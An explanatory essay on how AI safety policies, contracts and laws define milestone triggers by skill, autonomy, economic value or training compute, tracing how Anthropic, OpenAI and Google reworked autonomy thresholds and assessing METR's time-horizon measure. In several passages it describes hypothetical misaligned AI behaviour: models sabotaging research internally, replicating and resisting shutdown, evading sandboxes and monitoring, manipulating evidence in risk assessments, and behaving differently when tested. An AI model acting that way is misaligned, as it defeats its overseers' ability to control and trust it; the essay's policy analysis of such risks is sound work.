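# Autonomy, skill or economic value: how AI milestone clauses define their triggers

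## What is a milestone clause, and what can it be tied to?

A milestone clause is a provision in a policy, contract or law that takes effect when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level. AI developers put these clauses in their safety policies, the published frameworks that link levels of AI capability to safeguards. Milestone clauses also appear in commercial agreements and statutes. The condition that brings a clause into effect is its trigger. It can be based on how well a system does a task, how independently of humans it works, how much money it makes, or a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used to train it.

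*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the usual form for safety policies: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release or further development. Part of the appeal is that people can accept such a commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, X will arrive. Someone who expects X next year expects the safeguards to be needed then, while someone who thinks X will never arrive expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

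### The five parts of a clause

A milestone clause tied to "capability X" needs to specify a property, how to measure it, the level at which the clause takes effect, who decides whether a system has reached that level, and what happens when one does.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a short example called "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). A model reaches this level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. This definition includes only a property (doing AI researchers' work) and a level (any team's work, in full, at a similar cost).

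The other parts are elsewhere in the document. For the measure, Google uses tests it calls early warning evaluations, and it may add its own records of how much AI has sped up its research. Google is also the judge, since its staff make the assessment and what it calls "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The consequence is a recommendation to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at "Security level 4", together with a written argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low. Google can still settle for weaker security if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

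It is easy to leave out who judges whether the milestone has been met. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists five questions for anyone who writes rules for AI models: which risks, which models, which metric, which threshold and which requirements. These cover nearly the same topics as the five parts, but none is about who decides.

### Four kinds of trigger

A system meets a skill trigger by being competent at a task, whoever directs or supervises the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a typical one for known chemical and biological weapons, covering AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, like this one, at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The natural measure is uplift, which is how much a system improves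 a person's chance of completing a task. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes one way to measure it. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates.

A system meets an autonomy trigger when it can work, or is allowed to work, without human direction or checking. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) includes the phrase "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It also requires that people rely heavily on the system and that the system has extensive access to sensitive assets. These two conditions concern how people deploy and depend on the system rather than what it can do, so the threshold is partly a usage threshold.

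Value triggers depend on profit, revenue or the share of paid work that a system can do. The best-known example is in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, but they also appear in safety policies. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research adds a price test to what is otherwise a skill trigger. It covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

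A compute trigger counts the operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, which one of its recitals defines as the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Heim and Koessler put the cost of that much computing at about $7 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. The number of operations is a proxy for the model's skill, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

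### What "autonomy" can mean

Drafters use the word "autonomy" for at least three different things, and a clause that does not choose between them is hard to apply.

Autonomy can mean the ability to work unaided or permission to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme built for ExxonMobil that grades the two separately. The paper compares this to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a signature first. Ability sets a ceiling, and the company picks a level of permission at or below it. The levels run from "hands on", where a person calls the system for each small task, to "mind off", where people set policies and the system does the rest.

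Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They describe how one agent (a system that acts in an environment through software tools) would handle the same request for economic research at different levels of autonomy, with its model and tools unchanged. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent plans and carries out the research while the user watches. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can change without changing the model.

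It also matters what the system has permission to do. The tools, access and permissions that people give a system are generally called affordances. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs all day with nobody watching but can only call a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous and almost harmless. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who approved it. Zheng and colleagues give the contrast that matters to an oil company: a coding agent's changes to a software repository are reversible, but commands to an industrial chemical process are not. A clause based only on whether a human approves each step would put the calculator agent in the same class as an unsupervised agent running a chemical plant.

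The remaining sense is propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two agents with equal ability and equal access may differ in whether they stay within their instructions. Google lists "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" as separate inputs when it identifies risks. Anthropic recommends that developers of systems in high-stakes settings show evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Evaluators have to observe a system to learn its propensities, because they can't infer them from its design documents or access rights. Even then, the system may behave differently when it detects a test.

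Existing tests do not clearly separate autonomy from skill. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how well an agent completes tasks, but not whether anyone lets it work alone.

### Three imaginary systems

Three invented cases help to keep the triggers apart.

- **System A** is an expert adviser. It answers questions about, say, microbiology as well as a specialist would, but it has no tools and can do nothing except reply.
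- **System B** is an agent of middling skill. Its owner has given it email, payment and administrator access across a company's systems, and nobody supervises it.
- **System C** is a fleet of highly skilled research agents. They could carry on by themselves, but humans approve their work before anything comes of it.

Suppose that the skill trigger requires expert performance, and that the drafter has to choose between ability and permission when writing the autonomy trigger.

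| System | Skill | Autonomy: ability | Autonomy: permission | Value | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert adviser, no tools | Yes | No | No | Only if its advice sells widely | Probably |
| B: middling agent, wide access | No | Yes, for ordinary tasks | Yes | Only if it does enough routine paid work | Perhaps not |
| C: expert fleet, humans approve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it costs about as much as staff | Probably |

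The entries in the compute column are guesses, because a compute trigger depends on how a model was made, not on its characteristics. System A's "No" for ability is also uncertain. Karnofsky warns that a model which seems to lack a dangerous capability in testing may show it once someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Someone could give system A a new tool at any time by connecting it to a laboratory's ordering system.

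The table has no column for propensity because the descriptions don't specify it. System B's list of access rights would be the same whether the system was scrupulous or reckless.

### Five tests of a good trigger

A good trigger tracks the harm, fires early enough to be useful, can be measured, is hard to game, and lets a third party settle disputes about it. Heim and Koessler wrote that training compute has properties similar to all five, and that it also tracks a developer's budget and so spares small firms.

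Tracking the harm is the most basic of these. A trigger that does not fire when the danger is present produces a missed alarm, as a permission trigger would if System A coached a poisoner. One that fires when there is no danger produces a false alarm, as the same trigger would with the unsupervised calculator. Moving the trigger's level usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler note, for example, that a low compute threshold covers too many models and a high one too few. To reduce both errors, a drafter generally has to find a property that tracks the harm better.

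In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits tied partly to pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Anthropic's chief science officer replied that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability, while o3 scores 149. A limit set between their two losses would make both errors, because it would stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o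 and o3, which have roughly equal losses but score 127 and 149. These scores measure general capability, not harm, so in both comparisons loss falls short even as a measure of general capability.

Compute has a similar weakness. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had said most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at that level. If any of those models carried the risks the order was meant to address, a trigger at 10^26 would have missed them, though the EU's lower threshold might have caught them.

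Compute can trigger a clause earliest, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A skill test requires a model, and revenue comes only after people start using the product. Drafters can add a buffer to allow more time. Karnofsky suggests that safeguards take effect when tests show that the dangerous capability is near, and Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones for this purpose.

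Skill triggers are hard to measure. The ideal experiment for Karnofsky's weapons example would be to give determined amateurs some equipment and the model and see whether they can make and release a weapon, but no one can run that. Developers therefore use easier tests, which are reassuring only as long as models fail them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could feasibly run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude but easily measured metric can justify reporting duties and closer scrutiny, while costly safeguards should wait for a more precise one.

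Defining a trigger with a precise number does not prevent gaming. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable yet still have infinite perplexity, which is another way to express loss. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as changing the training objective, could leave honest people unsure whether anyone had cheated.

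Milestone clauses need someone outside the company to decide whether the trigger has been met, but few provide for this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination about risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the company's new risk reports but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Giving outsiders access to internal evidence does not solve everything either. The nonprofit evaluator METR saw such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings.

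### The case for autonomy and the case for skill

The case for autonomy begins with system B. A mistake in a draft does no damage until somebody acts on it, and a person who checks each step can catch it first. Zheng and colleagues describe what happens as a system is given more permission. At first it can only give bad advice. Then its errors become actions, though a supervisor can still interrupt or reverse them. At higher levels, nobody approves individual steps, and some steps are irreversible. A mediocre system with that much permission can do harm that a brilliant one limited to giving advice cannot do by itself. In their scheme, an agent with system B's skills would have to work under supervision because it is only middling. A skill trigger set at expert level would never fire for it. They also argue that levels defined by decision-making authority should outlast levels that depend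 on particular benchmarks, which go out of date.

The case for tying a clause to skill begins with system A. Karnofsky worries that a model could replace the expert adviser whom a would-be weapon maker cannot otherwise find, so that many more people could build such weapons. The human carries out and approves every step, but this supervision gives no protection because that human is the attacker. Karnofsky also notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A thief could remove a human approval step just as easily and would still have the model's skill.

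System C is harder for both sides. A permission trigger does not fire as long as people approve the fleet's work. That is correct if they understand the work, but if they can no longer follow the research they sign off on, the fleet is effectively unsupervised. Anthropic expects a version of this problem once AI automates research. AI systems might then produce much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and its reviewers would have to consider the possibility that those systems had manipulated the evidence.

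## Why did developers drop their separate autonomy thresholds?

The early safety policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a separate autonomy trigger, which a model could meet without any special skill with weapons. All three developers removed or weakened theirs between October 2024 and April 2025, giving different reasons. Most of those reasons apply equally to AI research ability, yet all three kept or added thresholds for it.

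### Anthropic: a threshold becomes a checkpoint

The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system with this ability can keep itself going without human help by obtaining money or computing power, running copies of itself and adapting when circumstances change. A model that reached the threshold would need Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include tighter security around its weights and stronger barriers to misuse.

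Anthropic's tests were provisional. The policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and staff later replaced them with ones they thought were better. In the update history on its website, Anthropic (2026) concedes that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before anyone changed the tests.

Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", mainly by changing what happened when a model reached it. Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but the ASL-3 safeguards would no longer be triggered automatically. The checkpoint was still based on two-to-eight-hour tasks, now specifically in software engineering.

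Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. Under that wording, a higher level of the same abilities could still require ASL-3, but Anthropic did not define such a level.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can "significantly advance AI development". Such a model could bring advances faster than the company could assess new risks. It might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

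Anthropic moved its concern about autonomy into the new threshold, which tested research skill. In May 2025 it wrote that the danger at the lower research level generally came from "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems, not from theft of model weights. If a model crossed that level, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, do not include replication.

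### OpenAI: from tracked to research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need it to smuggle out its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. The framework graded autonomy on four levels, and a model's score after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it.

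| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | Deploy it |
| Medium | Chain many actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks on a simple repository | Deploy it |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase, as a significant step towards self-improvement | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
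| Critical | Survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit with minimal instruction; or smuggle out its own weights past current security; or do AI research fully autonomously | Neither |

These levels mix autonomy with skill. Renting servers and surviving in the wild involve acting alone, but the High level concerns machine learning engineering. OpenAI's example of High is a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting. A model could therefore score High on "autonomy" while people checked all its work.

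Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split autonomy into parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with its own thresholds. Two other parts became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting capability thresholds. The first, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The second, autonomous replication and adaptation, is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts, to the point of causing severe harm. This second category excludes harm that draws on tracked capabilities such as hacking.

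For OpenAI to track a capability, the risk from it must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
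- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that the threat models for the two demoted parts were "not yet sufficiently mature", but it did not name a criterion that autonomy failed. A threat model is an account of how a capability would lead to harm, so the closest match is plausibility. Measurability may also have been a factor, since OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations". The framework itself allows a capability to be put in a research category if nobody can measure it rigorously yet, or if it does "not cause direct risks" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI did not say which ground applied to which category. By contrast, it called the risk from self-improvement "plausible,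 net new, and potentially irremediable".

On paper, this was a large change, because the ability to self-replicate no longer had a fixed consequence by itself. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have continued developing a model that could survive and replicate in the wild, unless safeguards lowered its score. In the 2025 version, the "potential response" listed for this ability is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI would still halt development if the model also crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity or self-improvement, as a model that capable might well do.

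Few critics objected when OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list with weaker obligations. Fortune (2025) reported that several people on social media even praised the new framework for putting more emphasis on such threats. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

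The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the research categories but raises a worry about one of them, "undermining safeguards", which a model might do without anyone noticing. OpenAI plans to respond by requiring safeguards that hold up against the "discovered" capability or propensity. This does not meet the objection, because OpenAI would first have to discover the problem.

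### Google: removed in a footnote

Google's first framework, in May 2024, included an "Autonomy level 1" threshold for models that could obtain resources by themselves and spend them on running extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google treated this as a misuse risk, worried that bad actors could direct such a model at many kinds of harm without a lack of resources limiting the scale. It listed misaligned AI separately, as a topic for future versions. Google had not yet decided which level of security or deployment safeguards each threshold required, so Autonomy level 1 never had a specific consequence beyond the general duty to draw up a response plan.

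Google removed the autonomy domain in version 2.0, in February 2025, and explained why in a footnote. It wrote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, it wrote that its threat models suggested heightened deployment safeguards were unnecessary and fairly basic security would be enough. The announcement blog post, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented the misalignment section as a leading feature and did not mention the removal.

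The security half of that argument does little to distinguish autonomy from biological and cyber risks, because Google recommended the same level of security for all three. The thresholds differed in deployment, where a model that could help with a biological attack needed special safeguards before release but one that could rent servers and copy itself did not.

The misalignment section also wasn't a direct replacement for the old level. Its two thresholds measured whether a model understood its own situation and could evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model might be good at this but bad at running a business that pays for its servers, or the reverse. Google also labelled the section exploratory. In version 3.0, released in September 2025, it described these thresholds as "for illustration only" and gave no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Google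 added such criteria in April 2026 in version 3.1, the newest on Google DeepMind's list. That version kept a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, in a new tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

Google's cyber thresholds changed in a similar way. In version 1.0, one of them covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 2.0 changed the condition to a drastic cut in the cost of such attacks and gave full automation as an example of how that might happen. By version 3.0, Google had dropped this threshold. The only remaining cyber threshold depended on how much a model adds to the expected harm from major attacks, regardless of how much of the work a human does. In the same version, Google's "autonomy" level for AI research became an "automation" level.

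### How well do the explanations hold up?

Google's argument about misuse and one of OpenAI's two reasons for a research category amount to the claim that autonomy is not a harm in itself. That claim is correct, though incomplete. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only call a calculator is harmless, and a model that only rents a server and runs a second copy of itself has not hurt anyone either. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, and replication would be at most a step towards that.

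But AI research ability is not a harm in itself either. OpenAI justifies its lower self-improvement threshold as an early milestone. Reaching it suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and the company wants to have made progress on its safeguards by then. A replication threshold could give similar early warning, and Anthropic's checkpoint served roughly that purpose.

The old triggers also tested autonomy narrowly, because they measured what a system was able to do, not what it was permitted to do. System B, the middling agent with administrator access and no supervisor, would probably have scored Medium on OpenAI's scale, a score that allowed deployment. The argument that autonomy alone is harmless is therefore stronger against triggers like these than against one that considers what a system can access.

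Only Anthropic said that it had set the level too low. This is plausible for a test built on two-to-eight-hour tasks, since a model could complete a few hours of programming and still be unable to earn enough to support itself and evade shutdown. But the usual remedy for a low threshold is to raise it. The explanation also does not fit OpenAI, whose Critical level required a model to survive at a profit with little instruction. An early critic, the blogger thezvi, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the High level for autonomy seemed too high. OpenAI justified that level by saying that a model at High could speed up research but could not yet keep improving itself, and would still lack computing power. The company also called all its levels speculative.

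Weak measurement is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI cited it, but only in general terms. Anthropic admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the resulting error was probably small. When Anthropic replaced the replication threshold, it also stopped relying on tests specified in advance for any of its thresholds. Instead, it would make a positive case that a model was far enough from each one.

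Yet research ability has also been hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the lower research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It responded by writing sabotage risk reports for new frontier models whether or not they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept a research threshold despite the poor measurements, and it could have done the same for replication.

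A less flattering explanation is that developers wanted fewer constraints as their models approached the thresholds. The timing gives this some support. Google deleted its autonomy level in February 2025, having planned to implement its first framework by early that year. OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy in the same document in which it said it was "on the cusp" of more capable and "increasingly agentic" systems. In all three cases, the change reduced what the developer had to do when a model became able to replicate.

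There is also evidence against self-interest as the explanation. The developers accepted heavy obligations elsewhere. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with Critical self-improvement ability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Google recommended its highest level of security for fully automated AI research. Anthropic eventually adopted ASL-3 protections, which its current policy lists under chemical and biological weapons. A company that only wanted to avoid those protections could have loosened that threshold as well. Self-interest remains possible, but the published record does not establish it.

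OpenAI's explanation, that the threat models were immature, best accounts for why replication was treated differently from AI research. For research, a developer can describe the path to harm in a few steps: AI speeds up AI development, new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can test them, and safeguards fall behind. For replication, someone still has to explain what the copies would do, why nobody could shut them down, and why a threshold for hacking or weapons would not already cover the harm. All three developers set their triggers in 2023 or 2024, before publishing answers to those questions. The lack of published answers is a reason to work them out, and it does not show that the danger is small.

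### Where autonomy remains

Autonomy is still part of other thresholds. OpenAI's Critical levels include a model that can carry out every step of making a biological threat "without human intervention", and one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, also without human help. OpenAI also warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around the sandboxes and monitoring that contain it, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. In each case, autonomy matters because it is combined with a dangerous skill. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems similarly combines autonomy with reliance and access instead of a dangerous skill.

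The word "autonomy" also still appears in risk assessments. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic states that "Autonomy threat model 1" applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Unlike the old thresholds, this definition concerns what a system does rather than what it could do.

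Developers can also cite a model's lack of autonomy as evidence of safety. OpenAI lists several arguments that might show that the remaining risk is low when a model reaches a threshold that calls for protection against misalignment. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and another is that restricted permissions keep it from taking harmful actions. OpenAI would need to test for autonomy to make the first argument, even though it no longer has a threshold for autonomy alone.

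## Can autonomy be measured well enough to put in a clause?

The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A drafter could write a number of hours directly into a clause. Anthropic's old test with two-to-eight-hour tasks rested on a similar idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the best models soon score close to the maximum on ordinary benchmarks, which can then no longer tell them apart. Measuring tasks in hours of human work puts very weak and very strong models on one scale.

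### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with clear instructions and test of success. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

METR then times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.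 The people start with no knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that supplies tools and feeds the results back to the model. Staff first adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. In the real test, the agent attempts each task six times within limits on time and text. Staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

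The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. It has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6 per doubling, the model has about a 65% chance on an eight-hour task and 35% on a 32-hour one.

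### What happens at higher reliability

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon of the same imaginary model. β × log₂(h / t) must then equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, compared with 16 hours at 50%. With a steeper slope of 1.0, the 80% horizon would be about 6.1 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how far anyone could trust them to work alone.

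One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about the measure's limits, notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In the example, the 98% horizon is about 11 minutes. That figure is unreliable because METR fits only two numbers per model, so data from the middle of the curve affect its ends. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with very few faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

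Errors also compound when an agent does one task after another. Suppose it has to complete five 3.2-hour tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For ten tasks, it is about 11%. If a person catches each failure and lets the agent try once more, the chance of success per task rises to 96%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 82%.

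Real failures are not independent, though. The five tasks add up to 16 hours, and on the curve the model has a 50% chance of completing a single 16-hour task, not 33%. This may be because an agent can find and fix its earlier mistakes during a long task. Failures also cluster by task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt does not help on a task that the agent always fails, and a supervisor could not identify those tasks from a clause that specified "80% reliability".

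### How precise are the estimates?

These are METR's estimates for three Anthropic models, published between December 2025 and May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Roughly 8.5 to 55 hours |

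A clause could take effect at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours is well below that, but its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer and a regulator could cite the same measurement and disagree about whether the model had reached any threshold in that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, although she works at METR and thinks its benchmarks are among the best available. The benchmarks include few very long tasks, and the human times for these are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

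The analysis also adds uncertainty. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A correction like this could move a model from just above a contractual threshold to below it, even though the model hadn't changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. If METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

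The growth rate is more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is about 131 days on the larger suite. The growth rate helps a drafter guess when models will reach a level, but a trigger depends on whether a particular model has reached it.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also require different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a policy set levels at intervals such as one, ten and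 100 hours, each level would need its own justification.

### When models outrun the tasks

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model passes nearly everything, the midpoint of the curve lies beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data can move it a long way. By February 2026, METR considered even its enlarged suite nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so that model's estimate is only a minimum. METR's log lists no new estimate between then and September.

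Evaluators can still assess stronger models. In September METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on a single task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. The judgement may be sound, but drafters could not turn it into a number of hours for a clause.

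METR released a new version of its time horizon plot in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the analysis. The new version added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on work that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none that was clearly useful.

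The new tasks can measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. Three people attempting one 40-hour task would need 120 paid hours, and some would fail. Open-ended work also needs human markers, who may disagree. A clause that cites a time horizon has to allow for the possibility that nobody will have tasks long enough to measure it by the time the clause matters.

### Autonomy or skill?

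The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR says it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a human 16 hours in only a few hours. The horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent can run, since a poor agent can keep making mistakes for days.

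There is a reasonable case for calling METR's time horizon a measure of autonomy. Nobody helps the agent during a run, so it has to plan, notice errors and recover from them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because they can be solved separately. A model that knew a great deal but lost track of its work would do badly. METR also tends to prioritise evaluations that people will use to assess autonomy-related risks.

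This covers only the ability to work unaided, and only part of that. METR chooses the goal, writes the instructions, supplies the tools and decides what counts as success. Its older tasks never required an agent to consult anyone. The METR author points out that it is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake and that their environments do not change while the agent works. An agent operating freely on a company's systems would face both a changing environment and penalties for single mistakes.

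System C, the fleet of expert researchers, would have a long time horizon whether or not people approved its work. System B, the middling agent with administrator access, would have a shorter one with or without that access. A trigger tied to time horizons would rank the two systems as a skill trigger would, and is best understood as a skill trigger for long, well-specified tasks.

It also covers a narrow set of skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use.

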